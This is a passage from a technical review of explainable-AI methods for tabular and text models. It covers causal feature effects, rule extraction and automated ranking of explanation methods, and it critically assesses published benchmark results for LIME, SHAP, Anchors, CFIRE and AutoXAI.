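Without monotonicity, the data give only bounds. Suppose applicants choose a long or a short repayment period at random, and half of each group get a loan. The period may make no difference to anyone, or it may decide every case, with half the applicants needing a long period and the other half a short one. The necessity of a long period could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, while assuming monotonicity gives exactly 0. When Galhotra and colleagues simulated a non-monotonic effect of age, their estimates stayed within 5% of the truth as long as their measure of the violation was below 0.25.

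### Effects estimated without a full graph

Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers present methods intended to work with less knowledge. *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (Li, Tran and colleagues, 2022) defines the effect of a yes-or-no feature as the change in the probability of the predicted class when the feature goes from 0 to 1 and all other features stay at chosen values. For the toy applicant, the effects are 1 for income and 0 for savings and the guarantor.

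They prove that for a direct cause of the prediction, this effect equals the difference between two ordinary conditional probabilities, with the other direct causes held fixed. For any other feature, the effect is 0. Computing the effects therefore requires identifying only the direct causes, which an algorithm can find from the data because the prediction causes none of the features. The theorem assumes that no common cause is missing from the data and that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph.

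The toy data violate the second assumption. Once we know either someone's income or their savings, the other adds no information about the loan, so a search could identify either one as the direct cause. We could settle the matter by querying the lender's model on an applicant with savings and no income. Estimating this effect from data therefore makes sense mainly when nobody can query the model.

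Li and colleagues also look for features that have an effect in combination. In the German credit data, being a foreign worker counted against applicants, but skilled foreign workers with no other debtors or guarantors mostly had good credit. For one prediction on each of three datasets, they compared their top single features with those of LIME and SHAP. All three methods shared four out of five features on Adult and three out of four on Mushroom. On German credit, LIME shared all three of their features and SHAP shared two. This overlap doesn't show that the features are causes, since no one knows the true causal graph for these datasets.

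Cheng and colleagues give conditions under which a model's response to its inputs reveals causes of the real outcome. For each feature, they measure how much the prediction changes when that feature goes from 0 to 1, averaged over all cases. If the model has learned the true probabilities, every relevant variable is in the data and no feature is an effect of the outcome, this average is non-zero for the outcome's direct causes and zero for every other feature. An analyst then needs to know only which features come before the outcome, not how they affect one another.

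When a direct cause is missing from the data, a measured proxy takes its place, as ice cream sales do for heat. Cheng and colleagues count such a proxy as a correct finding. That suits an expert who wants to check whether a model relies on plausible signals, but it would mislead someone who wants to prevent drownings. A price cut on ice cream could also get a non-zero effect, because including it improves the estimate of how much of the sales came from the heat. An independence test can detect this error, since price cuts on their own are independent of drownings, but it misses other false causes that arise from longer chains of hidden variables.

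### Actual causality

The methods above estimate general effects and apply them to individual cases. Theories of actual causality instead define what caused a particular event, even when there was a backup cause. The toy applicant's guarantor is a backup for her savings, so removing the savings alone doesn't change the decision. A feature's degree of responsibility for the decision is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other features that must change before this feature becomes decisive. Income has a responsibility of 1, while savings and the guarantor each have 1/2 because each becomes decisive once the other is removed.

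Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, used responsibility as the right answer in a test. They generated ten random logical formulas for each size from three to ten variables and trained a neural network to reproduce each one perfectly. They then measured how far each method's scores were from the exact responsibilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. These are the averages for ten variables:

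| Method | Formulas with only AND and OR | Formulas that also use NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX (approximates responsibility) | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

The benchmark favours B-ReX, the paper's own method, because it scores methods against the quantity that B-ReX estimates. It would mark down even exact Shapley values. With independent features, the toy applicant's Shapley values are in the ratio 11 : 2 : 2 and her responsibilities in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, a divergence of about 0.03 although both are correct. Estimation error also seems to contribute. KernelSHAP and the Shapley method are meant to produce the same scores, but on one three-variable formula built from AND and OR, their top features matched the relevant ones 5% and 70% of the time, respectively. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues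 ran both at the software's default settings.

Their definition treats the features as causally independent, which is true of the variables in a formula. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues warn that this assumption is only an approximation for ordinary tabular data and may give inaccurate results.

In event logs, such as the sequence of steps in a patient's treatment, an early event can change later ones. If multi-organ failure causes a cardiac arrest, a counterfactual that removes the arrest but keeps the organ failure could not have happened. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) therefore drops the assumption that events are independent. Its tool, AC4PM, trains a neural network to generate realistic sequences. It looks for sequences that get a different prediction, then for the smallest set of changed events that accounts for the difference.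 It uses the time order of events instead of a causal graph drawn by experts.

Yaacov and colleagues tested AC4PM on 22 datasets, explaining ten predictions for each and repeating every explanation ten times. With a neural network as the classifier, AC4PM's explanations were more stable than LIME's on 17 datasets and shorter on 21. SHAP ran out of memory on 12 datasets and gave shorter explanations than AC4PM on 4 of the other 10. AC4PM was slow on long sequences, and its slowest average was 571 seconds per explanation, compared with 29 for LIME on the same data. These figures measure stability, length and speed, so we don't know whether the events AC4PM identifies are the true causes. AC4PM uses only a sample of the possible sequences, so Yaacov and colleagues describe its scores as estimates.

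### Regions that are both sufficient and necessary

A rule says where a prediction holds, but the same prediction may be common outside the rule. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region *A* of inputs and a region *B* of outputs such that inputs in *A* lead to *B* and inputs outside it do not. The measure to maximise is

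$$P\bigl(f(X)\in B\mid X\in A\bigr)\times P\bigl(f(X)\notin B\mid X\notin A\bigr).$$

If all eight inputs to the toy lender are equally likely, the rule "has an income" scores 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The rule "income and savings" scores 1 × 5/6 = 5/6, because one of the six applicants it doesn't cover also gets a loan.

Chen and colleagues treat the trained model as the whole causal system and make no claims about the world, so they need no causal graph. Their measure can still fail to identify which features the model uses. If savings always equal income, "has an income" and "has savings" both score 1. The version they use for training partly solves this by taking the selected features from one case and the rest from another, which breaks the link between income and savings. The scores become 3/4 for income and 1/4 for savings.

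The experiments compared their method, SNRE, with 17 others on neural networks trained on four tabular datasets. This is the measure on unseen cases:

| Dataset | SNRE | Best other method | LEWIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.503 |
| Consumer credit (GMSC) | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.347 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.675 |
| German credit | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.458 |

SNRE optimises the measure in the table, and the margin on German credit is within the variation between runs. Readers can learn little about LEWIS from its column, because LEWIS returns scores for features, not regions. Chen and colleagues made a region by drawing a box around the typical values of the features LEWIS selected. SNRE's regions have curved boundaries given by a quadratic equation in the selected features. These regions fit better than a box, but a loan applicant could not read the equation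 as she could read a rule. SNRE also requires a differentiable model, which excludes random forests.

### Rankings compared with a known causal structure

Checking a causal ranking requires data from a known causal graph. Galhotra and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applicants whose age and sex influence their credit score only through their savings and checking account status. LEWIS's scores were close to the true scores for all features. SHAP and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature) gave age and sex scores near 0 and ranked account status above them.

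SHAP's score near 0 for age is correct if the question is whether the model uses age directly, since ordinary Shapley values leave out effects that pass through other features. Galhotra and colleagues count the score against SHAP, and their result does show that SHAP can't find root causes, while LEWIS can when it has the right graph.

Cheng and colleagues tested their measure on Insurance, a simulated network of 26 variables in which the cost of a claim has three direct causes: damage to the car, the car's value and theft. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, both 98.6% accurate, and split each variable into yes-or-no categories. They then compared their measure's rankings with those from Shapley effects, a global measure based on Shapley values. For the logistic regression, their measure's top six categories all belonged to direct causes, while only four of the top ten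 did under Shapley effects. For the forest, Shapley effects ranked two categories of accident severity first, while their measure ranked three categories of car damage first. Accidents raise costs by damaging the car, so ranking accident severity first is a mistake only if the goal is to find direct causes.

None of these tests with a known answer included LIME. The comparisons with LIME used real datasets such as Adult. For Adult, Galhotra and colleagues took the causal graph from earlier publications and judged the rankings by whether they matched previous studies.

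### When the graph is wrong

Three accounts of why savings equal income fit the toy data, and each gives different causal Shapley values for the same applicant and model.

| Why savings equal income | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income determines savings | 12/24 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings determine income | 4/24 | 7/24 | 1/24 |
| An unmeasured cause determines both | 10/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |

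If savings determine income, perhaps because the savings are invested, setting savings to 1 also produces an income and guarantees the loan, so savings become the most important feature. If a wealthy family provides both, changing one does not change the other, and the causal scores are the same as the ordinary ones. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between these causal structures. An analyst who assumes the wrong one still gets scores that sum correctly and look just as precise.

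Cheng and colleagues measured the damage from missing causes on random graphs with 40 to 80 variables. With nothing hidden, their method recovered about 93% to 99% of the direct causes. They then hid direct causes that had no measured stand-in. With two hidden, recovery was 80% to 86%, and with six it was 69% to 74%. The models' accuracy also fell, from between 77% and 81% to between 63% and 68%, so poor accuracy can serve as a warning. These percentages seem to count only the true causes found, and not features wrongly named as causes. (The printed formula uses the union of the two sets, which could never give less than 100%.)

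### Advice to applicants and audits of models

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has no income, savings or guarantor, and she asks what would get her approved. According to a counterfactual on the model's inputs, she needs an income and either savings or a guarantor. If income leads to savings, getting a job is enough. But if family wealth caused both in the data, a job won't bring her savings, and the lender will refuse her again. Both predictions are consistent with the same model and data, so we need causal knowledge to choose between them.

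LEWIS finds such advice by searching for the change that takes the least effort and has a sufficiency of at least α, a level the user sets. Under its assumptions, the chance of a loan after the change must be at least *p* + α(1 − *p*), where *p* is the present chance for people like her. If *p* is 0.2 and α is 0.9, the chance must rise to at least 0.92. For 1,000 refused applicants in the simulated data, every recommendation reached the required sufficiency of 0.9 with the least possible effort. This test used the true graph, so the result doesn't show how well the advice would work with a graph guessed by experts.

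The ordinary scores are right for an auditor who wants to know what the model itself does. Janzing and colleagues justify them by distinguishing a person's real features from the values entered into the model. The two normally match, but changing one entered value doesn't change the person, so the other entries stay the same, whatever the causal relations among the real features.

If the law forbade lenders to consider savings, an auditor who looked only at the causal score of 0 could wrongly conclude that the toy lender complied. The ordinary score of 1/24 shows that its model does use savings. Computing this score requires querying the model about people with an income and no savings, who never appear in the data. That is acceptable for an auditor, who wants to know how the model would treat such people.

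Audits of a model's effect on people need a causal graph. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set its prices by the customer's distance from competing stores. Income was not an input, so it could not have an ordinary influence score, yet poorer customers paid more because they tended to live further from those stores. Showing that income was responsible requires a causal account of how income affects where people live.

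## Which properties of a dataset change which method does best?

Data alone can't justify a causal explanation, but some properties of a dataset can be measured directly, such as its number of features and how strongly they are correlated. Several large comparisons test whether these properties affect which explanation method does best.

### The number of features

*A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences* (Doumard, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison. It used 304 classification datasets with 1 to 13 features from the public repository OpenML, and trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and a set of boosted trees on each. It compared LIME, SHAP and a coalition-based method, which groups correlated features and computes Shapley values from only some of the coalitions (subsets of features), a quarter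 of them in this study. All three were judged against the "complete method", which evaluates every coalition. Six features have 64 coalitions and 13 have 8,192, so the complete method soon becomes too slow.

With fewer than six features, KernelSHAP's scores were closest to the reference and LIME's were farthest from it. With more features, the coalition-based method's scores were closer than KernelSHAP's. This order was the same for all four models. LIME was slow on small datasets but faster than KernelSHAP and the coalition-based method on larger ones. The running time of TreeSHAP, which works only on tree models, hardly changed.

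A method that differs from the reference may still describe the model in use correctly. TreeSHAP differed from the reference even though it had the whole dataset as background and so should compute marginal Shapley values exactly. This is probably because the complete method, which serves as the reference, retrains the model without the missing features, a step that Doumard and colleagues say SHAP avoids. If so, the reference partly describes models other than the one in use.

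For small datasets, Doumard and colleagues recommend coalition-based methods for precise explanations of single predictions, and SHAP for a readable overall picture. For larger ones, they recommend TreeSHAP if a tree model is accurate enough, and otherwise KernelSHAP or LIME with fewer samples and less precision. They put the boundary between small and large between 11 and 15 features, although they tested nothing above 13. The claim that Shapley values take more computation as features are added is well supported, since it follows from the number of coalitions. Only this comparison supports the change in the methods' ranking at six features.

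Some effects of the number of features are just arithmetic. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and a complexity metric, the entropy of the scores. The maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of features, so it ranges from 1.39 for the smallest of their 32 datasets, with 4 features, to 7.48 for the largest, with 1,776. Entropy would therefore rise with the number of features even if every explanation spread its scores evenly. No other dataset had more than 150 features, so the largest one may have strongly affected the correlation. Dividing the entropy by its maximum would make datasets easier to compare.

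Doumard and colleagues' measure of how far a method concentrates importance on a few features has a similar problem. They use the area under the curve of cumulative importance, which they state equals 1 when a single feature gets all the importance. By their formula, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2*p*) for *p* features, or 0.75 for two features and 0.96 for 13. SHAP scored higher than the other methods on this measure, but the comparison is fair only between datasets with the same number of features.

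### Correlated features and interactions

Doumard and colleagues illustrated the effect of correlation by explaining a random forest that predicts heart disease in 462 South African men. Two of its features, obesity (body mass index) and adiposity (estimated body fat), have a correlation of 0.72. According to LIME and SHAP, higher obesity lowered the predicted risk. The coalition-based methods ranked obesity as more important and tended to give a man high scores for both features or low scores for both.

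Doumard and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP went wrong because they treat the features as independent. But the forest may really lower its prediction when obesity rises and body fat stays the same, perhaps because a heavy man without much fat has more muscle. Raising only the obesity value in the forest's input and checking the output would show whether the forest does this.

Janzing and colleagues' example with two identical inputs and the analysis in *GRANITE* leave little doubt that correlated features make methods disagree. No single method is best for correlated data, because the right score depends on what the user wants to know.

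Carmichael and Scheirer's tests and the rule that Koriche and colleagues' method can miss are also good evidence that interactions make explanations worse. But in Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic tests, interactions made every method worse without changing which one did best.

### Irrelevant features and noisy labels

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 24 datasets with two features each, using four levels of correlation and flipping 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels. In half of the datasets, the label depends on both features through XOR, which is true when exactly one of them is true. In the other half, the label is the opposite of the first feature, and the second feature has no effect of its own. They trained decision trees and compared six methods: LIME, another local surrogate method, three versions of SHAP, and Tree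 Interpreter, which adds up how the prediction changes along the path through a tree.

LIME and the other surrogate method gave both features similar scores even when only the first mattered, so Ayad and colleagues advise against surrogate methods for data with irrelevant features. They also advise against Tree Interpreter for very noisy data, because it was the most sensitive to noise. Where SHAP suits the task, they recommend its faster versions, since all three versions gave very similar scores.

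Their comparison with the correct scores is less convincing. When only the first feature matters, they set the correct score to 1 for the first feature and to the correlation between the two features for the second. With a correlation of 0.9 and no noise, the features' shares of the total are 0.53 and 0.47. The decision tree for that dataset uses only the first feature, so shares of 1 and 0 would describe it perfectly but count as wrong. This may be why SHAP ended up farthest from the supposedly correct scores.

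Noise is also a problem because flipping half of the labels leaves nothing to learn. One tree trained on such labels used only the feature meant to be irrelevant, so a faithful explanation of it would again count as wrong. The advice about irrelevant features and noise rests on one study of very small artificial problems.

Ayad and colleagues also tested random forests on four real datasets. SHAP was more stable than LIME on Adult and Heart, while LIME was the most stable on German credit, by small margins. On Adult, most methods shared at least nine of their top ten features, but any two lists of ten must overlap that much because Adult has only 11 features in this study.

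### Building rules from influence scores

Influence scores can also be raw material for rules, so the effect of the data on the scores carries over to the rules. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, present a method that turns the scores for many single predictions into a set of rules for the whole model. For each class, it works as follows:

1. It takes the inputs that the model assigns to the class and computes influence scores for each. A feature counts as important for an input if it has more than 1% of the total absolute score.
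2. It finds sets of features that are important together for at least 1% of these inputs. It keeps only closed sets, to which no feature can be added without losing some of the inputs. If income is important whenever savings are, for example, "savings" alone is not closed, but "income and savings" may be.
3. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the values of the inputs concerned. If the box contains too many inputs from other classes, a decision tree at most seven levels deep divides it into smaller boxes.
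4. It chooses boxes one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. Each box is a rule with a lower and an upper limit on every feature it uses.

CFIRE repeats this with scores from KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and keeps the set of rules that best matches the model on the inputs used to build the rules. Keeping only closed sets reduces the number of candidates without limiting rule length. An earlier method, CEGA, limits its sets to three features, and its rules were often too general to be accurate.

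Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 tabular datasets with 4 to 57 features. They trained 50 neural networks on each dataset because equally accurate networks can rely on different features. They compared rule sets by F1-score, which combines correctness with coverage. CFIRE scored higher than Anchors on 13 datasets when both could use the same number of rules. With no limit on its rules, Anchors scored higher on eight datasets, CFIRE on five, and they tied on one. The extra rules can make a model much harder to read. On the credit dataset HELOC, Anchors needed an average of 68 rules, and CFIRE needed 14.

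CFIRE also produced rules with better-than-chance precision for every class in all but 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed to do so for 564 networks when limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, and for 65 without a limit.

### Which scores make the best rules?

Müller and colleagues then compared the rules built from each of the three sources. No source produced usable rules for four of the networks. A single source gave the best F1-score, precision, coverage and number of rules together for only 120 of the other 696. That source was KernelSHAP in 52% of those cases, Integrated Gradients in 27% and LIME in 21%.

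For 120 of the 696 networks, a single source did best on all four measures. If the best of the three sources for each measure were random, this would happen for about 26 networks (1 in 27). So some sources do suit some networks better overall, but for most networks the best source depends on the measure.

The average F1-scores for half of the datasets show how much the source can matter:

| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
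|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Diggle | 8 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Beans | 16 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Integrated Gradients did at least 0.04 worse than KernelSHAP on five of the seven datasets with 13 or fewer features. On the seven datasets with more features, it was never more than 0.02 worse. The number of features may not be the cause, since four of the five datasets with the larger gaps also have three or more classes. Müller and colleagues didn't test this pattern, so it is only a hypothesis for further work.

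They also measured how well the rules match the scores they came from. For each new input that the rules and the model classify the same way, they calculated the share of features in the applicable rule that the source method also marks as important. If the rule uses income and savings but the source method marks income and the guarantor, the share is 1/2. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 for KernelSHAP, 0.49 to 0.99 for Integrated Gradients and 0.31 to 0.93 for LIME. LIME averaged below 0.7 on all seven datasets with two classes and above 0.7 on six of the seven with more than two.

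A rule set can match the model's predictions without matching the influence scores. On the breast cancer data, the rules built from LIME had an F1-score of 0.82, but only 31% of the features in them were important to LIME for the inputs in question. This measure is lenient, because a rule with one important feature scores 1 even if it leaves out nine other important features. A feature also needs only 1% of the total score to count as important.

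### Rules that contradict one another

CFIRE builds the rules for each class separately, so one input may satisfy rules for two classes. CFIRE then uses the rule that was more accurate on the inputs it was built from, but a person who sees both rules gets contradictory explanations. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity as the share of inputs covered by rules for more than one class. On HELOC, the rules from KernelSHAP and LIME both had an F1-score of 0.87, but ambiguity was 79% for KernelSHAP and 30% for LIME. On the Diggle dataset, ambiguity was between 2% and 6% for all three sources.

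One way to reduce ambiguity is to count how often each rule decides a prediction, then remove rules, starting with those that do so least often, as long as accuracy stays within a set tolerance. In a test on 2,100 rule sets, three for each network, removing only rules that never decided a prediction cut ambiguity by 5% to 21% on average, depending on the source. With a tolerance of 5%, ambiguity fell by 32% to 47% and the number of rules by 31% to 45%, while the average F1-score on new data fell by less than 0.1%. On the dataset AutoUniv, however, 30% to 50% of inputs remained ambiguous. CFIRE's rules match the models poorly on that dataset, and the networks themselves are only about 41% accurate.

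### Cutting numerical features into ranges

CFIRE takes the limits in its rules from the data, but Anchors first divides every numerical feature into ranges and can use only the boundaries of those ranges. Suppose a lender requires an income of 30,000, and Anchors divides income at 20,000, 35,000 and 50,000. An applicant with 32,000 falls in a range that includes both people who get a loan and people who don't, and no income condition available to Anchors separates them. Anchors will keep adding conditions on other features, which makes the rule longer but still doesn't separate the two groups by income.

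Delaunay tested five ways to make the cuts. Quartiles and deciles divide the data into four or ten equal groups, and k-means groups similar values. Entropy cuts choose points that best separate the model's predicted classes. MDLP, which is based on the minimum description length principle, does the same but adds a cut only when the better separation justifies an extra range. These are the F1-scores of the anchors, combining precision with coverage among inputs that get the same prediction:

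| Dataset | Quartiles | Deciles | k-means | Entropy | MDLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circles | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Moons | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Titanic | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Adult | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65–0.96 |

MDLP did best overall and usually gave the shortest rules, with an average of 2.6 conditions on Titanic against 3.5 for quartiles. On Adult, quartiles gave both higher scores and shorter rules. Delaunay used four kinds of models, but their scores are identical on every dataset except Adult, so the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Still, the gap on Titanic is large enough to justify trying other cuts after a poor anchor before giving up on rules. LIME seems less sensitive to the choice of cuts, judging by the results of *When Feature Representation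 Changes Local Explanations*.

Text requires a similar choice, because Anchors must replace the words outside the rule. On film reviews, replacing them with a neutral placeholder gave F1-scores of 0.98 to 1.00, while random words of the same grammatical type gave 0.35 to 0.52. On tweets, random words did better for all four models, scoring 0.56 to 0.85 against 0.27 to 0.44 for the placeholder. Allowing rules about the absence of words scored higher still on tweets, at 0.82 to 0.95. These results come from ten texts per dataset, so they mainly show that one default setting won't suit every text.

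### Does the metric matter more than the data?

The study by Pereira and colleagues is the clearest case in which the best method depends on the metric. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how much the output changes. They sorted the results into 20 groups by the model's F1-score and by whether all three of their models classified the case correctly or all misclassified it.

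In all 20 groups, Feature Ablation had the highest average on one faithfulness metric, and LIME had the lowest average for the largest change in an explanation after small changes to the input. For the average change, LIME and Feature Ablation each did best in 10 groups. The three methods scored almost the same on a second faithfulness metric, which removes features in order of importance.

Pereira and colleagues point out that the first faithfulness metric tests features in much the same way as Feature Ablation scores them, so Feature Ablation's near-perfect results on that metric are weak evidence that it is the better method. They conclude that explanation quality depends more on the dataset's complexity than on the model's accuracy. Their evidence is limited, because the number of features correlated only weakly to moderately with every metric except the complexity metric. Each group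 also averages over several datasets, which could hide cases where the best method differs between datasets.

In the CFIRE results, which Müller and colleagues list by dataset, the metric and the data matter about equally for the choice of source. KernelSHAP had the best average F1-score, or tied for it, on 9 of the 14 datasets, while Integrated Gradients gave the fewest rules on 9. Switching the measure from F1-score to the number of rules changes the best source on half of the datasets. If we keep the F1-score and compare two datasets picked at random, the best source also differs about half of the time.

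When methods compute different quantities, the choice of metric probably matters more than the dataset. For example, LIME and SHAP compute different quantities, and each did best on a different measure in Naretto and colleagues' benchmark. The dataset matters more for settings within a method, such as where Anchors cuts a feature into ranges, because the best setting differs between Titanic and Adult even when everyone agrees on what a good rule is.

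## How can candidate methods be ranked, by hand or by software?

The best method can change with the dataset and the metric, so a practitioner has to compare candidates on the model in use and then combine the results to choose one. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 43 researchers and practitioners how they had chosen and checked explanations in a recent project.

### How people choose at present

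Twenty of the 43 respondents (46.5%) gave a method's popularity as a reason for choosing it, and 18 (41.9%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The popularity figure is about choosing a method within a class, such as SHAP from among the feature-influence methods, so it doesn't show why people prefer scores to rules. Respondents could give several reasons, and more of them (53.5%) mentioned easy implementation or good documentation than popularity.

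Nine of the 43 had used only models simple enough to read directly, so they had no separate explanation to check. Among the other 34, the two figures are 47.1% and 44.1%. Ten of the 34 cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice, and eight said they did not know which method to choose. Twelve had used a quantitative metric to check whether the explanations were correct. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

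The sample is small, and about two thirds of the participants worked at universities. Still, their answers fit the 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, in which most people who had encountered conflicting explanations had no systematic way to resolve them.

### A weighted score worked out by hand

The simplest systematic method is to score each candidate from 0 to 1 on several properties, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. In this invented example, an auditor cares most about faithfulness and an applicant cares most about brevity. The auditor's weights for faithfulness, stability and brevity are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the applicant's are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

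| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Brevity | Auditor's total | Applicant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Anchors | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

SHAP scores 0.2 higher than Anchors on both faithfulness and stability, and 0.5 lower on brevity. If brevity has weight *b*, the other two weights sum to 1 − *b*, so SHAP's overall lead is 0.2(1 − *b*) − 0.5*b* = 0.2 − 0.7*b*. Anchors therefore has the higher total whenever *b* is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29, however the remaining weight is divided. This threshold is more useful than either total, because someone who is sure that brevity deserves less than a quarter of the weight can choose SHAP without settling the exact weights.

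A weighted sum also lets a high score on one property make up for a very low score on another. Suppose a third method names income as the only reason for every decision, and scores 0.2 for faithfulness and 1 for both stability and brevity. With the applicant's weights, its total would be 0.76, well above SHAP's. Requiring a faithfulness score of at least 0.6 before applying the weights would exclude it.

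The ranking also depends on how the scores are scaled. If we rescale each property so that the better of the two original methods gets 1 and the other gets 0, both methods total 0.5 for the applicant, and Anchors is no longer ahead.

The example also assumes that 0.9 for SHAP and 0.7 for Anchors come from the same test of faithfulness, although a rule's precision and a surrogate's adherence are not comparable. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 studies and identifies 20 criteria for evaluating explanations without human participants. It cites findings that results often change when researchers change a test's settings, so a score may reflect the test more than the explanation. The review excludes methods that produce only counterfactuals, because researchers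 typically evaluate these by separate criteria. Repeating the comparison with different test settings is a minimum check for anyone ranking methods by hand.

### AutoXAI: searching for the best method and settings

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, present AutoXAI, software that automates such a ranking. Their first use case is a fictional data scientist, Alice, whose colleague Bob is a physician. Bob wants to know why a neural network predicted a certain course of diabetes for a patient. AutoXAI works as follows:

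1. Alice supplies the dataset and the model. She chooses the question ("Why this prediction?"), the form of the answer (a score for each feature) and the properties that matter, with a weight for each.
2. AutoXAI keeps the methods whose tags match the question and form, here LIME and Kernel SHAP, along with the metrics that apply to them.
3. For each method, it searches for the best settings, such as the number of features to show and the number of altered inputs to generate. A statistical model of the results so far suggests which settings to try next. Alice allows 25 rounds.
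4. In each round, it generates explanations and measures their stability (the ratio *L* from earlier), fidelity and length.
5. It rescales the results so that higher is better on every metric, then ranks the candidates by

$$A=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c}w_q s_q,$$

where *c* is the number of properties, *w* a property's weight and *s* its rescaled result.

Alice and Bob give stability a weight of 1, fidelity 2 and brevity 0.5. These are some of the results on a dataset of 442 patients with ten features:

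| Method | Features shown | Stability | Fidelity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| LIME | 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| LIME | 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 |
| SHAP | 3 | −0.319 | −0.975 | 0.745 | −0.633 |
| SHAP | 5 | 0.014 | −1.000 | 0.139 | −0.639 |

The highest total is (0.727 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 1.351)/3 = 1.023, for an explanation that names a single feature. If we lower the weight of brevity from 0.5 to 0.45, the explanation with three features comes first, and if we lower it below about 0.22, the one with five features does. Cugny and colleagues suggest that Bob look at explanations of different lengths and decide how many features he needs, rather than automatically accept the top result.

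On a second diabetes dataset, LIME ranked above SHAP when the explanations showed one or three features, but below it when they showed five.

SHAP's poor fidelity in the table may come partly from the metric, which predicts the change in output by multiplying each feature's score by the change in that feature. This is correct only if the score is a slope, whereas Shapley values are contributions. Cugny and colleagues suggest instead that the neural network may make little use of relationships between features.

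Computing stability for LIME took 488 seconds. AutoXAI can reduce this to 1.2 seconds by reusing earlier results and stopping once the average settles. These shortcuts also raised the standard deviation of the stability result from 0.64 to 3.12, on an average of about −70 before rescaling. A difference as small as that between 1.023 and 1.019 could easily be noise.

In the second use case, a fictional security manager asks for example messages to learn what kinds a spam filter gets wrong, so AutoXAI compares three methods that pick typical messages. The clustering method k-medoids ranks first with 16 examples, but MMD-critic does better among sets of at most five. AutoXAI doesn't compare examples with influence scores, because the user chooses the form of the explanation before the ranking starts.

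### o-MEGA: influence methods for text

*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models that match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. It compares 11 influence methods, using 512 matching pairs in which human annotators marked the words that justified the match. It scores each method for faithfulness, by deleting or keeping the highest-scoring words, and for plausibility, by comparing those words with the ones the annotators marked.

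Occlusion, which hides parts of the text, came first with 0.963 for faithfulness and 0.675 for plausibility, an average of 0.819. Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, came second with 0.967 and 0.627.

Plausibility nearly decides the ranking, even though it has the same weight as faithfulness and measures agreement with people rather than with the model. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.354 to 0.675 across the 11 methods, while faithfulness scores ranged only from 0.927 to 0.967. Gradient SHAP would overtake Occlusion only if faithfulness had more than 92% of the weight.

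The winner also depended on the search. When Kriš and colleagues combined the two properties into one score, even an exhaustive search of the configurations chose Saliency, a gradient method, with a score of 0.784. An exhaustive search that kept the properties separate chose Occlusion, with scores that average 0.80. They don't explain why the first search missed this better result. Two other algorithms that kept the properties separate also chose Saliency.

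### Rating different kinds of explanation

Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, compare different kinds of explanation for a bank's fraud detector. The candidates are SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, rules from a global surrogate tree, and similar past transactions. Each gets a rating from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which the framework combines into three scores:

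- Compliance = 0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability
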